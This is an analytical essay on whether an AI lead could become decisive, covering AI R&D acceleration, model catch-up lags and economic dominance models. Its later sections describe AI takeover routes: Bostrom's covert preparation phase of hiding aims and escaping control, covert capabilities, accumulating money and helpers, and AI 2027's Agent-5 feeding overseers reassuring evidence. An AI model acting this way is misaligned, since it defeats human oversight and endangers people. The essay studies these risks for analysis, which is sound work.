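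Bostrom thinks a rival who monitored the leader closely could still need months to change its approach. A commenter on Grace's post asked why a government that had obtained the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the rival might be slow to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. AI could presumably shorten both delays, since a system good at AI research would also be good at adapting code.

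A lead in capability also doesn't translate directly into an equal lead in power. A system that is eight times as capable on some scale might win only slightly more often than its rival, and a trailing rival with eight times as many chips could make up some of the difference by running more copies of its own system.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a guest argument to Grace's post, tried to estimate how large a jump in productivity a small group would need to outcompete everyone else. New technologies usually spread because a small group can gain more by selling them than by hoarding them, and because the rest of the world does more research in total. A team with a billion-dollar budget would therefore need something like a 10,000-fold jump. A thousandfold jump would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the formula, a three-month lead produces a 10,000-fold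 advantage only if capability doubles about once a week.

Leading AI companies are now much larger than Christiano's example. By the same calculation, a project that spent $100 billion would need its capability to rise a hundredfold, which a three-month lead would allow if capability doubled every two weeks. Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the whole economy if it can dominate a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the major powers. Yudkowsky would also dispute the comparison with world output. He suspects a moderately well-funded project could match all the effort humanity devotes to AI research, because very few people do that research, they spend years at school first, and they exchange ideas slowly by talking.

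Christiano accepts that a lead could become decisive if the relative value of different resources changed abruptly. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90% if AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource. He thinks this is unlikely, particularly if people see it coming. By his estimate, a decisive lead is possible, but entering an intelligence explosion first is far from enough to secure one.

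### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public evidence on the speed of such a process comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

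METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so the public cannot check the main grounds for METR's judgement.

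In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate from METR's figures that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of arriving by November 2026. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

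*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, and AI has not made that computing power grow faster. All the extra progress must therefore come from better algorithms, which need to improve about two to three times as fast as before. But finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as thought. In a simple model that gives labour and computing power equal weight, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to around ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve times.

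In her model, a shortage of computing power could also restrain an explosion. If the number of chips is fixed, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast. The limit would be stricter if every discovery needed a fixed amount of experimentation, because extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips.

This matters most for a software-only explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed. Suppose that doubling both research inputs, labour and computing power, eventually doubles software efficiency r times, so that software becomes twice as efficient if r is 1 and four times as efficient if r is 2. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so if labour were the only input, progress would accelerate whenever r exceeded 1. If computing power has equal weight and stays fixed, doubling the number of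 researchers counts as only half a doubling of inputs, so r must exceed 2. With an r of 1.5, progress would accelerate in the first case and fade in the second.

Supporters of a software-only explosion reply that better researchers would choose better experiments and that more efficient algorithms would reduce the compute each experiment needs. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

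Who ends up ahead depends partly on the kind of explosion. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three sources of feedback: better software, better chip designs and more chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country by default, and an explosion that includes chip production to spread it across many countries and industries. A company can install new code throughout its data centres far more quickly and secretly than it can build a chip factory.

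METR's figure alone cannot show that Anthropic is pulling away, because rivals may also be using AI to speed up their research. If the leader and a follower three months behind both go from doubling every six months to doubling every three, the ratio between them rises only from 1.4 to 2. But if the leader moved at 1.9 times the old rate for a year while everyone else stayed at the old rate, its lead would grow by almost eleven months of progress at that rate. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other developers. That may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks, so the lower estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic is pulling away either.

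A simple model by Tom Davidson, one of several that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts, predicts superintelligence in around a year if a software-only explosion is possible. If that year contained ten equal doublings, a follower three months behind would begin its own explosion long before the leader finished, and the leader would be about six times as capable. This would be a large advantage, but far less than Christiano's 10,000 or even the hundredfold rise that a much richer project would need. A year-long takeoff would therefore probably produce several contenders, unless the leader could slow the others down or growth sped up sharply near the end.

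### How quickly do rivals catch up?

The lag between closed AI models, which developers keep on their own servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a rough measure of how fast AI technology spreads. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier gaps were similar. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

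Other measurements are similar. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier analysis. The gap is longer in computer hacking, which could matter more in a struggle between AI projects. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute put this gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

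All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only if one counts its internal models. In an intelligence explosion, unreleased systems would matter most, because a company could use each new model to build the next without releasing it. The gap between the best systems might then grow while the gap between public ones stayed the same.

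Falling costs help followers catch up. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost roughly halves in the 93 days by which Kimi trails. A follower can then offer abilities the leader had earlier to many more users than the leader could at first. But the estimate covers the cost of running a model, and a leader also benefits when its money pays for more AI researchers.

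Some followers also learn directly from the leader through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This gives them some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts do not think this is the only reason for their progress. The Chinese developers have also learned to do more with less computing power.

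Today's gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals is a poor guide to the gap during an intelligence explosion. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers could achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They ask whether China would overtake American companies that slowed down, but the distinction also matters if those companies speed up. A follower that relies on distillation needs access to the leader's latest model, and would lose it if the leader stopped offering that model to customers.

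A rival could catch up by theft even if the leader released nothing. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the model would cut L to almost nothing in a day. But the thief would still need chips to run the model, and with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies, so the gap might open again.

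US policy now targets both routes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using such centres abroad to get around limits on chip exports. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If capability doubled every three months, widening the gap from three months to nine would raise the leader's advantage from 2 times to 8 times.

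The controls on China do not help one American company get ahead of another. American companies can buy the same chips and hire one another's researchers, so the leader's closest rival may well be another American company. Unless something holds that company back too, at least two contenders would remain, and each might try to sabotage the other.

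## Could a lead in AI grow into economic dominance?

The leader in AI could end up producing almost everything in the world just by investing and trading, if its economy grew faster and faster and its rivals could not keep up. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay that he calls speculative, Tom Davidson examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without aggression and without breaking any international norm.

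### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the larger one's relative lead stays the same, so the US economy would still be about eight times as large as Britain's after both had doubled.

Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country can already use its output to build more machines and do more research, but not to add many more workers. AI and robots would make that possible, and the added workers would produce output that could be used to build more of them. Doubling both workers and machines would roughly double output, which by itself would give steady exponential growth. But research would also keep improving the technology, so each doubling would take less time than the one before.

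He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.01, an economy of size 2 starts out growing at 2% a year and an economy of size 1 at 1%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
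|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, but the argument only requires growth to become fast enough before it levels off. A footnote to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* shows how fast. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's, it is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead, but once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings. The leader is then 128 times as large and produces over 99% of their combined output. The same lead in time gives the leader a larger advantage as growth speeds up, which also happens with AI capability during an intelligence explosion.

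### Trade, supply chains and splits

Trade makes this harder for a single country. Countries that trade freely share in one another's growth, so the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the United States starts at 1 and a bloc of all other countries starts at 3, with k still at 0.01, the equation puts the bloc at 30 after 30 years and the United States at only 1.4. The US share of world output falls from 25% to under 5%. A country that wants to outgrow the world therefore has to start with more than half of world output, or belong to a bloc that does.

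Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to dominate the world economy. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 70% of the total, and the same rise would give China two thirds. This comparison only weakly supports the claim, since Britain's rise took four centuries and stopped far short of half the world economy. A bloc could become dominant more easily, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

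No country makes everything its economy needs, either. Essential steps in chip production, for example, take place in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could do without the company. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive but doubts that this would stop a determined leader. If the break reduced every country's output to a third, a leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. An economy that doubles every year or faster would soon make up such losses.

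But his example assumes that both sides suffer equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output while the other countries lost one third of theirs, the leader's share would drop to about 43%, and the others could then outgrow it.

A bloc might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to start. Davidson finds this argument interesting but thinks it could fail in several ways. A bloc of democracies might trust its shared ideology to hold it together, and the government of a single country could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

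### Can followers copy fast enough?

Davidson finds one objection, diffusion, fairly convincing. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. This helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century, which economists call catch-up growth.

An AI leader would also have strong reasons to share. Its AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build advanced robots with existing German machines. Both sides would gain a great deal, so American companies would compete to make such deals. The first robots would then be in Germany, where they would build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that made the United States richer, and Chinese AI companies might take the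 business instead.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies extending their existing controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try.

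Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates how readily technology would spread to other countries. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argues that foreign engineers would copy at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance 100 times as fast, they would need months or years to take its products apart and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. He also expects leaks to become rarer, because human employees would no longer know the important secrets. He thinks even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

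Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying as well as invention, and that a copier has the advantage of starting with clues. He was assuming that other countries would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader would have superintelligence. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He agreed that copying could be too slow against such an opponent.

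Davidson expects the software explosion to level off and followers to then get AI about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories took many more years to multiply, the followers would have time to catch up. But Kokotajlo expects the industrial build-up to overlap with the software explosion and to go so fast that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful productive capacity. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive if factories and robots multiplied within months, but probably not if they needed a decade.

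Followers may also fall behind without anyone holding them back. In 1800 Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution has long been available to everyone. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models poor countries as following the same path of automation as rich ones, some years later. One reason for the delay is that automation saves less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer $15,000 if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but adds $48,000 to the employer's costs if it replaces a worker in Malawi who costs $2,000.

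The delay depends on how quickly machines get cheaper. If machines cost ten times more relative to wages in one country than in another, and machine costs halve every three years, the first country automates about ten years later. Historical lags have been similar. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. With a ten-year lag and growth that rises to 18% a year under full automation, Latham-Proença calculates that incomes in developing countries would end up about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag.

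That calculation shows how far a country can fall behind even if it is free to copy. It is weaker evidence about whether the leader would pull far ahead of its closest competitors, because China and Europe have high enough wages, and enough factories and engineers, to automate much sooner than Malawi.

### Space and single companies

A temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, which Davidson calls "grabbing new resources". Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest would have over a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives.

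In one scenario Davidson describes, each country claims a share of the solar system in proportion to its economy. This would preserve a country's lead without widening it. Without new resources, a leader that produced 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and the others would catch up. If it had taken 90% of the solar system by then, they could not catch up. In the second scenario, whoever reaches space first gains a disproportionate share, so a country with 60% of world output might take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson doesn't say which scenario is more realistic. Other countries would have good reason to object if they saw either one coming.

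In an appendix, he considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it almost all the world's cognitive labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before a competitor caught up. The world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so the company would have to acquire a smaller amount and use it to produce more. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

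Davidson estimates that soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, $1 trillion would need almost nine years to become $400 trillion. He later added that the time should be counted from the end of the software explosion, when the AI would be much more capable, and that this makes the scenario more plausible. He still considers it unlikely, partly because governments would have strong security reasons to intervene. A company would have an advantage over a country because it can more easily refuse deals that help its competitors to copy it.

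### Why most economists expect much slower growth

These scenarios require growth far beyond what most economists expect. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and the median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. The economists' median forecast rose to 3.5% a year if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. At that rate, a country 14 years ahead of another would have an economy just 1.6 times as large.

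The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave. Earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity because businesses had to reorganise around them. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Ageing populations, trade wars and political instability could cancel out some of the gains. No developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. The economists were far from certain, however, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 in the scenario with rapid AI progress ran from 1% to 7%.

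The survey ended in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. But its timing may not explain the low forecasts, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

The most important reason for doubt is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls bottlenecks, the things that an economy is still bad at. Growth depends on them, he explains in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, a review of an earlier report by Davidson. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Such productivity has made food so cheap that farming has shrunk from about half of the US economy to a couple of percent, and further improvements in farming hardly affect the economy as a whole. Self-driving cars would replace drivers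 but wouldn't get anyone across town much faster. An AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories would have to wait for someone to build one.

Davidson replied that very large gains would not need such inventions. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people already consume over $1 million worth of goods and services a year. If AI let everyone consume that much, average income would rise a hundredfold, which over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. This shows that people could use a much larger output, but not that the economy could build enough houses, cars and hospitals in 18 years.

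Estimates of growth thus depend heavily on how much physical work AI can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year, fast enough to double output in five years. Faster research adds very little to this growth because it is still held up by physical tasks such as experiments. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce explosive growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations that can. Growth in them still became explosive near full automation after Epoch added cautious investors, underinvestment in AI research and workers who could not change jobs. If people remain necessary for even a modest part of production, Jones's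 bottlenecks would probably prevent explosive growth.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

A leader can also pull away because its rivals can't close the gap, even if they have access to similar ideas. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when this would happen. He defines "decisive economic advantage" as a situation in which economic feedback widens the leader's advantage until the follower can't realistically restore the balance.

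The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and follows several gaps between them:

- the technology gap, Δx, in the quality of their AI
- the deployment gap, Δz, in how widely their economies use it
- the hardware gap, Δh, in the chips, data centres and energy available to run it
- the capital gap, Δκ, in other productive assets such as factories.

Together these determine the gap in income per person, Δy:

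Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, and an income gap of 4.6 means the leader is 100 times as rich.

The leader begins with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware, which then fades. What happens afterwards depends on two opposing tendencies. Gaps tend to close as knowledge spreads and the follower catches up. But they can also feed one another, because using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI is worth using more widely. If hardware is plentiful, the model reduces to two equations:

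yearly change in Δx = λₓΔx + βΔz

yearly change in Δz = ρΔx + λ_zΔz

The two λ terms describe what each gap does by itself. It shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. A λₓ of −0.14, for example, halves the technology gap in about five years. β is how much wider deployment improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. An initial lead dies away only if

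λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ

The follower catches up only if the gaps tend to close on balance and that tendency is stronger than the feedback between them, which Sytsma calls a development flywheel. Suppose each gap would shrink by 20% a year without this feedback, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the leader pulls away, although its technology is still spreading to the follower.

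The full model has four cases, depending on whether investment responds quickly to higher productivity and whether a lack of hardware limits the use of AI.

| Investment | Hardware | What decides whether the gap widens |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Plentiful | Whether technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than the follower catches up |
| Fast | Scarce | Whether the leader's extra income buys hardware, and so better AI, faster than the gaps close |
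| Slow | Plentiful | The same condition as with fast investment, though the income gap opens more slowly |
| Slow | Scarce | Whether technology, hardware and other capital build on one another faster than the gaps close |

Scarce hardware at first protects the follower, because the leader can't use its better AI as widely as it would like. But it can turn into a barrier if the leader is rich enough to build data centres faster. With fast investment, this happens when

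βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ)

where μ is how strongly an income gap feeds into the hardware gap. If the technology gap shrinks by 10% a year, the hardware gap by 20%, and μ is 0.1, the leader pulls away once β is above 0.1.

### How often does the leader win?

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow. AI workers were between 1 and 16 times as productive as people.

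In about 21% of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In another 28%, the gap was widening, but the leader's income was still less than 100 times the follower's by year 20. Many of these gaps were small, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich. If the follower grew at 2% a year, the leader would have to grow at about 28% a year to get that far ahead, so anyone who accepts the economists' forecasts should doubt these runs too.

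A longer head start made the gap larger but hardly affected whether it widened. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year one. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of runs in every combination.

These percentages depend on the range of λₓ that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities of dominance. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs began with a technology gap that grew by itself. A narrower or lower range would have produced far fewer decisive advantages. The upper end is also partly guesswork. Sytsma got about 0.5 by assuming that automating AI research makes software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances.

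Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ, his criterion for an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel drove 2. Judging by how he drew the values, close to 80% of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without one. The runs with an explosion also reached that gap sooner, after about ten years on average.

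Sytsma found that an intelligence explosion isn't necessary for dominance, since a leader could get there through ordinary feedback between income, hardware and experience, even if its AI never sped up AI research. He constructed an example in which AI is only about as productive as people and every gap would shrink by 20% a year if left alone. Strong feedback between deployment and learning still produced an income gap comparable to the one in his example of an intelligence explosion.

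The finding that an explosion is sufficient follows largely from how the model represents one. It represents an explosion as a positive λₓ, which means that the leader's technological advantage grows by itself even after copying and catch-up. But AI could improve explosively in several countries at once, with each copying the others, and λₓ would then be negative. The model therefore shows that if an explosion widens the technology gap, the income gap widens too, but it doesn't show that an explosion would widen the technology gap.

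The follower's chances of preventing a hundredfold gap also depended on what caused the gap. Sytsma tested two policies that began when the leader was five times as rich as the follower. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its AI progress and its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

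| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

In an explosion, the policies mostly weakened the effects of the technology gap without removing its cause. Even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average, compared with about seven years without an explosion. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosive runs if the follower began while its disadvantage was still small.

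Sytsma infers that when a follower acts matters more than how forcefully it acts. This fits the runs with an explosion better than the runs without one. In the latter, a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich could still raise its chance of success from 30% to 93% by acting more forcefully. Those results also come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma's equations keep the strength of each feedback constant however wide the gap becomes, which favours extreme outcomes. If copying became more rewarding as the follower fell further behind, the gap might stop growing, though possibly only after becoming very large. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely. He calculates that a decisive advantage could still arise without this assumption, but that AI would affect income gaps less while people remained important in production.

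### From a dominant country to a dominant AI

Economic dominance wouldn't necessarily give the leader control of the world. Davidson sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader from pulling ahead, and Sytsma leaves out alliances and military competition. The US economy is already many times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, which has nuclear weapons. Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, which doesn't by itself enable the leader to force others to obey.

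Both analyses also concern countries, blocs or companies that use AI, not AI systems acting for themselves. Sytsma assumes that AI reliably does what its operators intend and stays under human oversight, so his results can't show that an AI would become dominant. AI systems could do almost all the work in the leading country while people still owned the factories and decided what to do with the income. To dominate the world through economic growth, an AI would need to control that property, or the people and institutions that decide how to use it.

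An AI that controlled a country's companies might find it easier than the country's government would to turn a lead in AI into economic dominance. Davidson's main doubt is whether a country could stop its own companies from making deals that spread its technology. A single AI in charge of all those companies could refuse such deals, though copies of it working for competing companies might accept them.

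## What could a superintelligent AI do to gain power over human affairs?

An AI that had just become superintelligent would still be software running on computers that people own. To control human affairs, it would need money, helpers, machines or official authority. Many ideas about how it could get them come from a chapter of *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom lists the abilities that would matter most in a takeover.

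### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers":

- intelligence amplification, or improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, which means planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, which could win support or persuade people to release the AI
- hacking, which could bring in money, computers and infrastructure
- technology research, which could produce weapons and surveillance
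- economic productivity, which could pay for the rest.

An AI's ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 8* (2014), her summary of the chapter. An AI that hacked better than any intelligence agency would not qualify if the world's security engineers could together keep up with it. An AI with a superpower in technology research would by definition be ahead of every army's laboratories, but this doesn't show that any AI would have one.

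An AI would not need to start with all six. Bostrom argues that once a system can improve its own intelligence, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach". An AI that was brilliant at AI research but socially clumsy could design the social skills it lacked. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a very persuasive AI could instead get human researchers to improve it, and that one that was good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them.

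Some of these conversions are much slower than others. An AI that rewrites its own software may need only computing time, whereas one that starts with money has to hire people, rent laboratories and wait for results, and any of those people might notice something odd. Hiring a thousand researchers would not give the AI a superpower in Bostrom's sense either, because the rest of the world employs millions.

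Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, programmers build a "seed AI" that depends on them at first but gradually does more of the work of improving itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, this self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion, and the AI may develop whatever superpowers it still lacks. In the covert preparation phase, it works out a long-term plan, hides its aims from people who might shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. In the overt implementation phase, it is strong enough to act openly and might begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

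Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, whatever means it chose. But he assumes that it has no intellectual equals and that people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. These assumptions are close to two of the four premises needed for a takeover: that one system gets far ahead and that nobody stops it. His scenario therefore mainly supports the claim that great cognitive ability can be turned into power.

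He also argues that fairly modest abilities, such as humanity's present intelligence, would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe. This applies to a "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about risks to its own survival and internally united, with no opponents and unlimited time. An AI in the covert phase would have opponents and limited time, so the argument doesn't show that it could achieve as much.

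### Which advantages have to stay secret?

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2026), an essay on how one actor might use AI to dominate the rest, distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A public capability still works after others learn of it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, since a country can get its way by threatening to use them. A covert capability works only while it is hidden. If an AI company secretly built a swarm of armed drones, the swarm would be valuable only until the government found out. According to the essay, covert capabilities are likely to do more harm, because their owner has to use them rather than just threaten to.

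The essay is mainly about people and governments that control an AI, but the distinction also applies to an AI acting for itself. A state can announce that it has nuclear weapons because nobody can confiscate them. An AI whose owners can switch it off would gain nothing by announcing a plan to take over, so it would have to start with covert methods and move to public ones once switching it off had become impractical.

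In a mixed case, everyone knows about the capability but not its purpose. For example, a government might buy a million robots that it believes to be loyal. The AI that runs them would need to hide only what it intended to do with them.

### Money and human helpers

An AI could start earning money by selling software or advice, which would require only computers, an internet connection and customers. If it started with $1 million and doubled its money every month, it would have $1 trillion in 20 months, though no market would stay that profitable while one participant took so much out of it. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI making trillions of dollars by trading shares. Another replied that governments would shut down the stock markets before allowing this. A third was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping company, because it would already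 know how to deal with the physical world.

An AI could keep a small fortune secret but not a trillion dollars, though it might not need secrecy if it earned the money legally on behalf of a company that people trust. However, ownership lasts only as long as courts and banks recognise it, and a government could freeze the accounts within hours. Unless the AI's economy outgrew everyone else's, money would help it mainly by paying for something harder to take away.

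An AI without a body could also get people to do physical work for it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast of an intelligence explosion, describes how an AI might win over people in power. Its most advanced AI, Agent-5, becomes an adviser to most senior US officials within a few months. It gives better advice than anyone else, brokers favours between politicians and makes sure its overseers see only reassuring evidence.

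Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave out "superpersuasion", the idea that an AI could talk anyone into anything, because they are not sure it is possible. They think their story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is plausible partly because the officials already want to beat China, as Agent-5 recommends. Getting people to act against their own wishes would presumably take longer and fail more often. The AI can talk to people openly, but it has to hide its motives, and any helper who learned of them could expose it.

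### Computers, laboratories and factories

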